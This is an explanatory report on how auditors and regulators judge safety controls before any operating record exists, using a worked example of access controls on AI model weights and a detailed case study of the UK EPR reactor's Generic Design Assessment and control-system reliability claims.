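# Auditing Safety Controls Before Deployment, When There Is No Operating Record

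## What can be judged before a safety control has operated

A safety control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or limit harm. Examples include a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown system and an office rule that two people must approve before anyone copies a sensitive file. Auditors and regulators often have to decide whether a control is good enough before anyone has relied on it. They have little choice when the harm is rare and severe, because collecting an operating record would mean exposing people to the danger first.

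Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same kind of examination. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so the safeguards around a new model may have operated for only a few weeks, or not at all.

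*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to verify frontier AI companies' claims and also to evaluate their systems and practices against their stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. These tasks are different because an auditor could confirm a company's claim that two people approve every download of a model without knowing whether two approvals are enough.

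### Four questions about the same control

The word "effective" can refer to several separate judgements about a control. *Design adequacy* is whether the control would reduce the risk to the required level if it worked exactly as specified. *Implementation effectiveness* is whether the control matches its specification and performs to it in use. Its first component, *as-built conformity*, is whether the installed control matches the specification, which an inspector can check before operation. Its second, *operating effectiveness*, is whether the control works consistently over a period of real use. *Compliance* is whether an organisation did what a rule or its own policy requires, whether or not that is enough for safety. The auditor must judge each of these against a *criterion*, a standard fixed in advance.

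Approval of access to model weights is one example. Weights are the numbers in an AI model that are set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters and monitoring. Gomez and colleagues include weight security and access controls among the subjects for an internal auditor at an AI company. They also note that controls on the model's own behaviour, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, do not protect the weights from theft.

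Suppose a developer specifies a control on access to a model's weights. An engineer who needs the weights must submit a request with a reason. Two people outside the engineer's team read the reason and approve or refuse the request. After approval, software issues a credential that lasts seven days. The software also logs every request, approval and download. The criterion is that nobody can obtain the weights unless two other people have judged the reason sound.

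A control's design can be inadequate even when everything else works as intended. For example, a nightly backup might put a second copy of the weights on a storage server that the approval software does not guard, because nobody thought of that server when writing the specification. The software could match its specification, the approvers could do their job for years, and the company could follow its policy exactly, yet any administrator of the backup server could take the weights without approval.

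As-built conformity can also fail on its own. For example, a company's policy may require two approvals before the credential is issued, but a programmer sets up the software to issue it after one. The staff know the rule and keep collecting two approvals, so the company complies with its policy and six months of records show no violations. The software would still not stop anyone who decided to skip the second approval.

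The control can also fail because people become careless, even when the software works correctly. With a deadline near, the approvers stop reading the reasons and click through each request in seconds. The control no longer operates effectively, but the company still complies if its written policy requires only two recorded approvals. Compliance can also lapse with no loss of safety. For example, the policy requires a quarterly summary to the board of who had access, and nobody sends it for two quarters. An auditor engaged to check only compliance, by contract or under a statute, would report the missing summaries and have no reason to look at the backup server.

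### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

Accountants have built a similar separation into their standards. When a company hires an outside firm to run its payroll, the company's auditor needs some basis for trusting that firm's controls. The firm therefore hires its own auditor, who writes one report for all its clients. The international standard for this work, ISAE 3402 (reprinted in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization*, 2022), provides for two kinds of report.

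In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether, as of one date, the firm has described its system fairly and the controls in it are suitably designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor covers a period, usually at least six months, and also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout. The Type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and any deviations found, including those the auditor considers harmless.

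The test of design in ISAE 3402 requires that the firm has identified the risks that threaten its objectives, and that its controls "would, if operated as described, provide reasonable assurance" against those risks. This is close to design adequacy. But the firm usually sets its own objectives, and a modest objective is easier to meet, although the auditor has to consider whether the objectives are reasonable in the circumstances. If our developer's only stated objective were to log all access to the weights, a control that did not block anyone's access could count as suitably designed.

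A Type 1 report covers design adequacy and, at one date, as-built conformity. Under the text from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, the auditor must establish whether the controls in the description exist, through observation and inspection of records as well as by asking. Moore Kingston Smith's *ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3402 explained*, a guide from an accounting firm, labels the report "design only", which leaves out this check. The auditor must state in the report that he or she performed no procedures on operating effectiveness and expresses no opinion on it.

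American accountants use a parallel family of reports called SOC. SOC 1 is effectively equivalent to ISAE 3402, according to Moore Kingston Smith, and both deal with controls that affect clients' financial reporting. Access to model weights is outside that scope and would fit better under SOC 2, in which the auditor applies the Trust Services Criteria. SOC 2 reports come in the same two types, and the Wikipedia article *ISAE 3402* gives the period for the second type as 3 to 12 months. AI developers obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at these companies extends to governance across the organisation or to compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. A reader who sees "SOC 2" on a developer's website should therefore ask which type of report it is and which objectives it covers.

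For companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2201* requires auditors of internal control over financial reporting to test both the design and the operation of controls. Testing design means determining whether the controls would meet the company's objectives if competent people with the necessary authority operated them as prescribed. Testing operation means determining whether the controls are in fact operated as prescribed, and whether the people operating them have that competence and authority. If management replaces a control during the year, the auditor can rely on the new one only once it has been in effect long enough to test.

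### One control, from the drawing board to six months of use

An auditor of the weight-access control would begin with the design review. The auditor lists the ways weights could leave the company, draws the path of a request as a flowchart or decision table, and matches each risk to the control that should stop it. If done well, this step catches the backup server. It does not show whether the installed software matches the design. Because the review covers only the listed risks, it also misses any route that neither the developer nor the auditor imagined.

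The next step is a walkthrough. In the PCAOB's version, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin through the company's processes, using the same documents and systems as the staff and asking them along the way what they think the procedure requires. For this control, the auditor would sit beside an engineer who files a request, watch the two approvers handle it, see the credential arrive, and come back after seven days to check that it has expired. A good auditor would also file a request with only one approval to see whether the software refuses it, a test that takes minutes and would immediately expose the programmer's mistake.

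How much a walkthrough proves about later use depends on the kind of control. ISAE 3402 states that evidence that someone performed a manual control correctly at one time is not evidence that it was performed correctly at another. Software tends to do the same thing every time, so evidence that an automated control was designed and installed properly may also serve as evidence of its operation, provided that the auditor is satisfied with other controls, such as those over changes to the program. Our example combines both kinds. The lock that demands two approvals is software, so one careful test and a check of who can alter the code provide good evidence that it will keep working. The approvers, however, must read the reasons themselves, and they may do so more carefully during the walkthrough because they know an auditor is watching.

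Six months later the auditor can sample. If the log holds 400 grants of access, for example, the auditor might draw 60 at random and check who approved each one, when, and on what grounds. If the record for a grant is missing and no other procedure can replace it, the auditor has to count that grant as a deviation. If all 60 pass, that is evidence of consistency, but it is weaker than it sounds, because even if 17 of the 400 grants had lacked a proper approval, a random sample of 60 would have missed all of them about 6% of the time. Checking all 400 would remove that uncertainty, and for a control this important it may be worth the trouble.

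Larger samples do not help with the other limits. The auditor samples from the log, which has no entry for anyone who copied the weights without going through the approval software. Two names on a form do not establish that either person thought about the request. If nobody tried to steal anything in those six months, the record shows only how the control handles honest engineers. The PCAOB ranks types of tests by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily yield. Asking people is the weakest and is never sufficient alone, while observing them, inspecting documents, and independently performing the control again yield progressively stronger evidence.

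Before deployment, the auditor can only review the design and perhaps do a walkthrough on a system that is installed but not yet in use. ISAE 3402 lets an auditor issue a Type 2 report on a system that has run for less than six months, with an explanation for the short period, but a system that has not run at all has no operation to report on.

### Evidence that exists before operation

Without a record of use, the auditor has roughly five kinds of evidence to work with.

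Analysis means reasoning from the design, whether by tracing each risk to a control, calculating how failures of parts would combine, or proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. It can cover cases that no test would reach, but its conclusions can be wrong if its premises are wrong. They are also limited to what was analyzed, so a correct proof about the approval software doesn't show that the backup server is safe.

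Testing means running the control, or part of it, under artificial conditions. A test can reveal a wrong premise, which analysis alone cannot do. It covers only the conditions that the testers thought of and had the resources to create.

Experience with similar systems can be strong evidence when the design and the conditions of use are close. Deciding whether they are close enough takes judgement, and accountants are strict about it. Under ISAE 3402, an auditor may not use a control's good performance in an earlier period as a reason to reduce testing. Relying on the record of a different product in a different setting requires much more trust.

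Evidence about the development process includes the developers' qualifications, who reviewed the code, and how many defects were found and when. This evidence is plentiful before deployment, but it is hard to convert into a level of safety. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software document whose drafters declined to give guidance on predicting reliability from such measures, because the methods available to them did not give results that deserved confidence. A careful process makes serious faults less likely, but nobody can reliably quantify by how much.

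Expert judgement is used where the other four leave gaps. The other four also depend on it, since someone has to decide which risks belong on the list and which systems count as similar. Experts on very rare failures seldom get feedback that shows them how good their judgement is.

A safety case, the usual way of putting all this together, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer begins with a top claim, for instance that no outsider with the resources of a criminal gang can obtain the weights from a particular data centre, and breaks it into smaller claims. These might be that every copy sits behind the approval software, that the software refuses requests without two approvals, and that approvers recognise a bad reason. The developer then sets out the evidence and assumptions behind each smaller claim.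 An examiner can check whether the evidence is strong enough, whether the smaller claims, if true, establish the top one, and whether the assumptions hold (for example, that there are no other copies). Industries that must decide in advance use safety cases because they need no operating history, but even a well-organised case can rest on a guess.

### How much testing would be enough

Testing is the only one of the five kinds of evidence with a formula, and the formula sets a hard limit on what anyone can claim.

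The *probability of failure on demand*, p, is the chance that a protective system fails when it is needed. The system passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which that result had a chance of 5% or less, that is, any p for which (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small, the tester needs about 3/p failure-free trials to rule out a failure probability of p or higher.

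| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 100 demands | 299 trials | 5 hours, at one trial a minute |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 demands | 2,995 trials | 2 days, at one trial a minute |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 demands | 29,956 trials | 3 weeks, at one trial a minute |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | about 340,000 years, on one copy |

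The last row applies the same reasoning to a system that works continuously, such as a flight computer, where the chance of surviving t hours at a constant failure rate λ is e^(−λt). All the rows assume a test with no failures. A single failure raises the requirement for the 1-in-10,000 claim from about 30,000 trials to about 47,000. If the engineers then repair the fault, strictly the count starts again from zero, because the repaired control is a new version.

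In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for one failure of a highly reliable system. Their example system was allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. The expected wait is more than 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that budgets for such equipment rarely allow more than ten copies.

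Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the figure. They tried the reliability growth model, in which a tester tracks how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and then extends the trend, on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. Even if the trend held perfectly until the program met the target, finding the last bug that stood in the way would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Running several separately written programs side by side did not solve the problem either, because a tester would have to show that the programs do not fail together, which takes as much testing as before.

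Butler and Finelli's exception was accelerated testing, which is possible when a system rarely receives input. In their example, a system that receives one input a day and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input would need about 1.3 years of testing on average to show a failure. At one input a month, the figure drops to 16 days. They set this method aside because they were concerned with flight controls and other systems that receive several inputs a second, but many safety controls sit idle until they are needed. A script could file 30,000 requests with our weight-access software in a night and check that it refuses each one that lacks a second approval. The human approvers could not be tested this way, because at two minutes a request they would need a thousand hours, and they would notice it was a drill long before the end.

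For continuous systems with extreme requirements, Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a much lower requirement or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts that Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, similarly acknowledged in 1993 that no one can confirm the highest levels of dependability for software-based systems. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels one can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, reflects some of this. It highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but also states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

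### The Bayesian reply

Bayesian statisticians object to the 3/p rule because it leaves out everything known before the first trial. Assessors of a reactor protection system or an access control, for example, have already read the design and know who built it. In a Bayesian calculation, the assessor states a prior belief based on this knowledge as a probability, then updates it with the test results.

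Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any test, that the approval software has no relevant fault. The cautious assumption for the other 10% is a failure probability, p, of 1 in 10,000, since a worse control would tend to fail sooner in testing. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the software is fault-free is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ), which reaches 95% after about 7,500 trials. The prior belief cuts the testing to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, which often makes an infeasible test feasible.

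Prior belief in a system's reliability does not make extreme claims practical to test. An assessor who is already 90% sure that a system fails no more than once per billion hours would need about 750 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 85,000 years on a single copy, to become 95% sure. An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no tests, so that confidence comes entirely from prior belief. If an assessor has no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely, t hours without a failure give only an even chance of another t hours without one.

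The Bayesian reply is mathematically correct, but it leaves open where the 90% comes from. That figure has to come from analysis, evidence about the process, and judgement. An assessor can check such beliefs against how earlier systems turned out for moderate levels of reliability, but has nothing to check them against for extreme levels. Butler and Finelli had similarly argued that a statistical model for predicting software reliability may be less accurate than its rivals in the moderate range but more accurate in the extreme range, and that no feasible experiment would reveal this.

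### Assumptions, and opponents who adapt

Both calculations require representative trials, in which the test inputs resemble those in real use and come in similar proportions. The script that files 30,000 tidy requests will not include one from a contractor with two accounts, or one that arrives while the company is merging two teams. Similarly, test miles on dry motorways provide little evidence about how a driverless vehicle handles snow.

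The trials must also be independent. Thirty thousand copies of one request count as a single test. The failure probability must stay constant, and a software update can change it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to attach explicit conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when those conditions no longer hold. Finally, someone must be able to recognise a failure. This is easy with a lock, but when software judges whether text is dangerous, deciding whether each answer was right may take longer than running the test.

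Engineers can often satisfy these assumptions tolerably well when the threat is wear, weather or honest error, but an intelligent opponent violates them on purpose. For example, approval software might mishandle one sequence of characters that turns up in one of every billion random requests. A tester who runs 30,000 random requests will almost certainly see no failure and may properly report a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. That figure applies only to requests drawn at random. An attacker who finds the sequence in the source code and types it in will succeed every time. The attacker's attempts are also not independent of one another, because the attacker can learn from each refusal what to try next, and one success is easy to repeat and share.

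Accountants similarly distinguish between error and fraud. The PCAOB warns auditors that internal controls are usually more likely to fail against fraud than against honest mistakes, and expects them to pay more attention where the risk is higher. Gomez and colleagues describe the same effect over time in AI models, where assurance about a model's refusals and filters decays quickly as people find new ways of phrasing requests to get past them.

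Developers can hire people to attack a control before release, which gives much better evidence about opponents than any number of random trials. The attackers can report how much effort they spent. If five skilled people with access to the source code spent six weeks on the weight-access control and failed to get a copy, an auditor has good reason to think that a similar group with similar time would struggle too. There is no formula for converting that result into a probability of failure on demand, and it is much weaker evidence about a group with six months and help from an insider.

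## The UK EPR reactor's control system, judged on paper

Nuclear regulators judge a reactor's emergency shutdown system largely on paper. Britain does this before construction, through a formal procedure called Generic Design Assessment. The first design accepted under it was the UK EPR, a large pressurised water reactor from the French utility EDF and the French reactor builder AREVA. The review of its control system is unusually easy to follow because the companies claimed specific failure probabilities, the inspectors objected to them, and the regulator published its side of the argument.

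### How Generic Design Assessment works

A reactor vendor requests and pays for the assessment. Inspectors examine the design independently of any particular site, so several power stations can rely on the same review. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which was the Nuclear Directorate of the Health and Safety Executive until April 2011, assesses safety, while the Environment Agency assesses environmental effects.

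The UK EPR went through four assessment steps between July 2007 and 2011. Inspectors examined the companies' claims about the control system in Step 2, the arguments behind them in Step 3 and the evidence in Step 4, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011). This claims-arguments-evidence form is one way to lay out a safety case. For example, the reactor's main protection system has four parallel sets of equipment, and any two can vote to shut the reactor down. The sets must exchange data to vote, and a fault could spread along the same links. The claim is that the four sets remain independent. The argument is that the links carry only what the vote requires, and the evidence includes the communication protocols and the electrical separation arrangements. The inspector sampled this evidence and accepted it.

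The regulator judges a design against a published set of Safety Assessment Principles. A vendor may depart from a principle if it can justify the alternative. The principles are based on a legal duty to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), its technical guidance for these assessments, explains the duty. In many areas, vendors show that they have met it by following recognised good practice, without explicitly comparing costs and benefits. Where good practice does not settle the matter, a vendor must keep adding safety measures until the money, time or trouble the next one would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The principles also contain nine groups of numerical targets, each with a Basic Safety Level, which marks the most risk the regulator considers tolerable, and a stricter objective.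 A vendor that meets the targets must still make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

Inspectors read only a sample of a safety case and concentrate on the systems whose failure would matter most. Even so, over the whole UK EPR assessment they examined more than 4,000 documents, asked over 1,630 formal questions and held about 600 technical meetings. The British reactor's protection software did not exist yet, so the inspector sampled code and development records from Flamanville 3, an EPR then under construction in France.

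During the assessment, inspectors raise concerns in three grades. They use a query to request information, an observation to identify a possible shortfall, and a Regulatory Issue to warn the vendor that the design may fail the assessment unless the vendor deals with the problem. Concerns still open at the end get one of two further labels. The vendor must resolve a *GDA Issue* before anyone builds the safety-related parts of the "nuclear island", the buildings that hold the reactor and its main safety systems. The future operator must resolve an *Assessment Finding* later, for instance before equipment arrives on site or before the reactor raises power.

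Once the vendor has resolved every GDA Issue, the regulator can grant a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which means it considers the design suitable for construction on licensed British sites, subject to an assessment of each site. The confirmation lasts ten years and commits the regulator not to reopen what it has assessed unless the design or the state of knowledge changes. It does not authorise construction. An operator also needs a nuclear site licence and then, under that licence, specific permission before it pours the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance to vendors, *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), no output of the process is legally binding. A company may skip the assessment and apply directly for a site licence.

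### The Regulatory Issue of 16 April 2009

The inspectors raised one concern about the control system to the highest grade and set it out in the Health and Safety Executive's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), a letter to EDF and AREVA. Engineers sort a reactor's control equipment into classes by its importance to safety, and Class 1 has to meet the most demanding standards. The UK EPR's Class 1 Protection System, which shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling, ran on the Teleperm XS computer platform. A second platform, the Siemens SPPA-T2000, ran most of the plant's ordinary controls in Classes 2 and 3 and provided backup protection in case Teleperm XS failed.

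The inspectors judged this arrangement overly complex. The same company had originally developed both platforms, and the design connected them closely. The inspectors' most serious reservation about the connections was that lower-class systems could write to higher-class ones. For example, the operators' everyday screens belonged to Class 3 but could send the Protection System "permissives", signals that enable or block a protective action. The usual British practice is to let data flow only outward from a safety system, so that a fault in ordinary control software, written to looser standards, cannot stop the reactor from shutting down. In their letter, the inspectors also objected that the control room had no Class 1 displays or manual controls. Operators apparently had to use a Class 3 system to shut the reactor down by hand.

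These are faults of design adequacy, like the unguarded backup server in the example about access to model weights. The inspectors found them by reading descriptions of the architecture, without any operating record.

The other part of the dispute concerned the failure rates in the companies' risk analysis, which were once in 100,000 demands for the Protection System and once in 10,000 for the backup platform. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is the product of the two figures, or 1 in a billion.

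The inspectors compared this with Sizewell B, the only pressurised water reactor operating in Britain. The claim for its computerised protection system alone was 1 in 10,000. For the most frequent faults, the claim for that system combined with a second one was 1 in 10 million, which implies only 1 in 1,000 for the second system. The second system used simple magnetic hardware instead of a computer. EDF and AREVA were claiming a combined figure a hundred times better from two computer systems, one of which, as far as the inspectors knew, Siemens had not developed to the nuclear industry's standards for protection systems.

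The Health and Safety Executive wrote that the figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate", mainly because nuclear standards and guidance normally set 1 in 10,000 as the limit for any claim about a computer-based safety system. The claim for the Protection System, 1 in 100,000, went ten times beyond that limit. The claim for the backup equalled the limit for Class 1 equipment, although the backup was in Class 2 or 3. The inspectors added that British research had found significant difficulties in justifying claims of very high reliability for computer systems. Under the rule for failure-free testing, a claim of 1 in 100,000 would need about 300,000 consecutive representative trials without a failure.

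The companies could not simply claim lower reliability for the computers either. In their sensitivity study, which changed one input to see how far the result moved, more credible reliability figures raised the plant's estimated risk close to or above the Basic Safety Levels. The case that the whole reactor was tolerably safe therefore depended on two reliability figures that nobody could demonstrate.

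### What one shared cause does to the figure

Multiplying two failure probabilities is valid only when the failures are independent. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause disables two or more controls counted as independent, such as a programming error copied into both systems or a fault in a sensor that feeds both.

Suppose the main system fails with probability *a*, the backup fails independently with probability *b*, and a fraction *c* of the main system's failures also disable the backup. The chance of losing both is then *a* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *b*). With the companies' figures and *c* = 0, this is 1 in a billion. With *c* = 1%, it is 1/100,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001), or about 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times worse and is the figure claimed for Sizewell B.

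Almost all of that result comes from the shared causes, so making the backup ten times more reliable, or even perfect apart from those causes, would barely change it. To get within a factor of two of 1 in a billion, the companies would have had to show that no more than one main-system failure in 10,000 also disables the backup. The main system is supposed to fail only once in 100,000 demands, so nobody could observe enough failures to measure that fraction. An assessor would have to argue for it from differences between the systems, but both originally came from one company and they exchanged data constantly. The 1% is an illustration, but an assessor wouldn't have to be pessimistic to assume it.

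The Office for Nuclear Regulation applied the same reasoning in a follow-up document, *Issues Arising from RI02*. EDF and AREVA could multiply their figures only if they also showed that the systems were independent and diverse, meaning different enough in technology and design not to share the same faults. They had to identify every common component and argue why it could not disable more than one system.

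### A third system without computers

In the April letter the inspectors had suggested a backup built from hardware instead of software. They pointed out that Olkiluoto 3, the EPR then under construction in Finland, already had one. Such comparisons often matter in judging whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", because a vendor will struggle to argue that the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate if a sister plant has adopted it.

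EDF and AREVA agreed to add a Non-Computerised Safety System, built from relatively simple electronics and intended to protect the reactor if both computer platforms fail completely. They made network communication from the Protection System one-way, with any exceptions to be justified individually. They also added Class 1 displays and manual controls, and lowered their claims for the computers.

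| System | Claimed chance of failure on demand, 2009 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Protection System (Teleperm XS) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Backup on the SPPA-T2000 platform | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-Computerised Safety System | not in the design | 1 in 1,000 |
| Product, if all fail independently | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The product in the last row is unchanged, but engineers can hope to support each claim in the new column, and the combination tolerates shared faults much better. Suppose again that 1% of main-system failures also disable the other computer platform. Both computers then fail together about once in 500,000 demands. If the hardware system shares no faults with them, it fails in one in 1,000 of those cases. The overall figure is then about 1 in 500 million, twice as bad as the product in the table, whereas the same 1% made the original pair's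 figure a hundred times worse.

That calculation fails if one component serves all three systems, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation found such components. One set of modules prepares sensor signals for all three, and some of those modules contain computer technology. Another set selects which system's command reaches each pump or valve. If a shared part failed once in a million demands and disabled all three systems, the combined figure could be no better than one in a million. The regulator required a detailed justification of these parts and of the devices with embedded software that could be used in several lines of defence.

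The inspectors closed the Regulatory Issue in November 2010, before they had seen a detailed design of the new system. Most of the key actions were complete by then, and the inspectors moved the rest to a lower grade of concern. A year later, some of those were still open and came back as a GDA Issue with nine parts. By closing the Regulatory Issue, the inspectors had accepted the companies' direction before the companies supplied the evidence.

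### Production excellence and independent confidence building

The lower claims still needed support. Unlike wear in a relay, a software error is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs arrive, so hardware reliability data do not cover it. Britain therefore requires two separate bodies of evidence for the most important computer systems, and neither is sufficient alone.

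*Production excellence* is a demonstration that the developers followed appropriate standards from the specification to the final tests. *Independent confidence building* consists of checks on the finished software, separate from the developers' own, for errors that a careful process may have missed. EDF and AREVA were not familiar with this second requirement at first, and they questioned whether its methods were mature. Their case for the Protection System relied largely on production excellence. The regulator had them carry out pilot studies, which focused on three techniques.

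In statistical testing, engineers run the system through simulated plant emergencies it might meet in service and count any failures. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expected 50,000 tests to support the claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, and the companies had committed to at least 5,000. A system that failed once in 10,000 demands would have a 61% chance of passing 5,000 tests without a failure, but less than a 1% chance of passing 50,000. Passing 5,000 would therefore be weak evidence that the system failed less often than that. At the confidence level that 50,000 tests would provide, 5,000 tests could support a claim of only 1 in 1,000.

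Static analysis examines the program without running it. Engineers turn the requirements into a mathematical specification and check the code against it. EDF and AREVA tried this on some of the more complex parts of the specification and then agreed to apply it to all of the protection software.

The third technique checks for errors introduced by the compiler, which translates source code into the binary instructions a machine executes and can introduce errors even when the source code is correct. For the UK EPR, the companies examined a tool that translates the binary back into the original language, using different algorithms, so that engineers can compare the two versions. The inspector had already found a related weakness in the companies' test plans. For some tests they planned to use a simulator whose code came from a different version of the compiler, so the tested program would have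 differed slightly from the one running in the plant.

In late 2012, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* reported an agreed programme of "around 50,000 tests in total". The programme included compiler validation and static analysis as well as statistical tests on one configuration of the Protection System. In 2011 the inspector had asked for 50,000 statistical tests on representative hardware, and the later wording leaves it unclear whether the companies had promised exactly that. The regulator accepted a plan for producing evidence, along with pilot studies that made the plan credible, and left the operator to complete the main tests before the reactor raises power.

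### From 31 issues to acceptance

In December 2011 the regulator issued an interim acceptance that listed 31 GDA Issues for the reactor, six of which concerned the control system. One of these six arose because the inspectors had assessed an obsolete version of the SPPA-T2000 platform, while any plant built in Britain would use its successor. The companies compared the two versions in 14 documents, and the regulator accepted that the change did not affect safety.

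Another 24 documents described the hardware backup's functions, required reliability, response times and required differences from the computers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation concluded that the system could meet its key targets, and noted that AREVA already used the underlying technology elsewhere. The final safety case had to wait for factory tests of the first system, so this judgement was also based on a specification. So was the judgement on most links into the Protection System from lower-class equipment. The companies undertook to remove a number of these links, and promised compensating measures for two that they needed to keep for test equipment.

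An internal panel had to agree to the closure of each of the 31 issues, and it dealt with the last one on 7 December 2012. The Design Acceptance Confirmation followed on 13 December. Over the whole assessment, the companies added 82 changes to the reference design, including an extra storey on two of the buildings that house safety equipment.

The regulator acknowledged that full validation would have to wait until manufacturers finished the detailed designs or until the plant was under construction and being tested. Commissioning manuals for every control system and the detailed design of the hardware backup had been outside the scope from the start. In this report's terms, the confirmation covers design adequacy at the level of detail that existed in 2012, and as-built conformity was left to later checks on the finished plant.

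### What operating EPRs have revealed

EPRs have since started up in China, Finland and France. The best-known problem came at Taishan 1 in southern China, the first to enter commercial service. In June 2021 China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment reported that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged cladding, the metal tube that encloses the fuel. The operator shut the reactor down at the end of July and restarted it about a year later. EDF attributed the damage to mechanical wear of parts of the fuel assemblies, which it said it had also seen in several French reactors.

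Wear of this kind depends on how water flows and components vibrate over months in a real core, which is hard to predict on paper. When the British regulator grouped its 31 issues by topic in 2012, fuel and core design was not one of the topics, so the inspectors had seen nothing there serious enough to hold up acceptance. This is some evidence that a paper assessment can miss a problem that operation later exposes. It is weaker evidence that the assessment was poor, because the damage affected very few rods and existing experience with French reactors was at least as good a warning as anything in the design documents.

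Taishan 1 provides hardly any evidence about the verdict on the control system, because the fault was in the fuel and the British reactor has its own control architecture. Hinkley Point C in Somerset, the first British plant to use the design, was still under construction in late 2026. Even a long, incident-free record from other EPRs would not confirm a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. If the protection systems at four reactors were each called on twice a year, it would take about 3,750 years to accumulate 30,000 demands.

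### Cost, delay and the process since 2012

The regulator's work on the UK EPR cost about £32 million, which EDF and AREVA paid. The regulator says a vendor's other costs are significantly higher. The larger objection is to what the assessment adds to the plant. In January 2024 Stuart Crooks, the managing director of Hinkley Point C, told staff that adapting the design to British rules had required 7,000 changes, with 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. His figure is hard to compare with the 82 changes from the assessment, because a single proposal, such as an extra storey, breaks down into many detailed changes.

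The regulator's general argument is that assessing a design early should prevent worse delays later, because a drawing is cheaper for vendors to change than a building or a finished component. When EDF and AREVA wanted to leave out "smart" devices, such as sensors with embedded software, as too detailed for a generic review, the inspectors replied that justifying these devices takes so long that postponing it would risk late and expensive delays. They had the companies try out a justification method on two examples.

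This answers the complaint about delay well but the complaint about cost only partly, because a change made early may still not be worth making. The test of gross disproportion is meant to settle that, but in the April 2009 letter the inspectors supported the hardware backup by pointing to other reactors that had one, without weighing its cost against the risk it would remove. The arithmetic of common causes strongly supports this change, but it doesn't show that the other 81 were equally good value.

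The regulator has since shortened the process. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's 2019 guidance sets out three steps, with indicative times of 12, 12 and 24 months. Extra time to resolve GDA Issues should be the exception. A vendor may stop after the second step with a statement of the regulator's view so far, which does not amount to acceptance. The regulator will not assess a control system by itself, because it cannot judge the system without the reactor that the system is meant to protect.

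Two more designs, the American AP1000 and the Japanese-designed UK ABWR, completed the assessment in 2017, and a Chinese design, the UK HPR1000, followed in 2022. The Rolls-Royce SMR, a smaller British reactor, entered the third step in July 2024, with completion planned for the second half of 2026. The UK EPR's confirmation expired after ten years, in December 2022. By then construction at Hinkley Point C was well under way, under permissions the regulator had granted separately through the site licence.

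## The Vogtle reactors, checked against the approved design

American law requires a separate decision on whether a reactor has been built as designed, a question that Generic Design Assessment left open for the UK EPR. The regulator writes the criteria for that decision into the licence before construction. Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle power station near Waynesboro, Georgia, were the first reactors to complete the whole procedure. Both are AP1000s, pressurised water reactors from the American company Westinghouse.

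### Two decisions under Part 52

Under Part 52 of the US nuclear regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first certifies a standard design. A company that wants to build it then applies for a combined licence, which refers to the certified design and covers both construction and operation. Under the older procedure, a company received a construction permit, usually for a preliminary design, and applied for permission to operate later. One aim of Part 52 was to stop finished plants from standing idle while their owners waited for that permission.

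A combined licence does not by itself allow the company to load fuel. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to list in the licence the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must perform and the acceptance criteria for each, known together as ITAAC. These must be "necessary and sufficient" to provide reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will operate it, in conformity with the licence, the Act and the NRC's rules. Before operation, the NRC must formally find that the plant meets every criterion. The NRC therefore judges whether the design is adequate at certification, and later decides mainly whether the company built the plant as approved.

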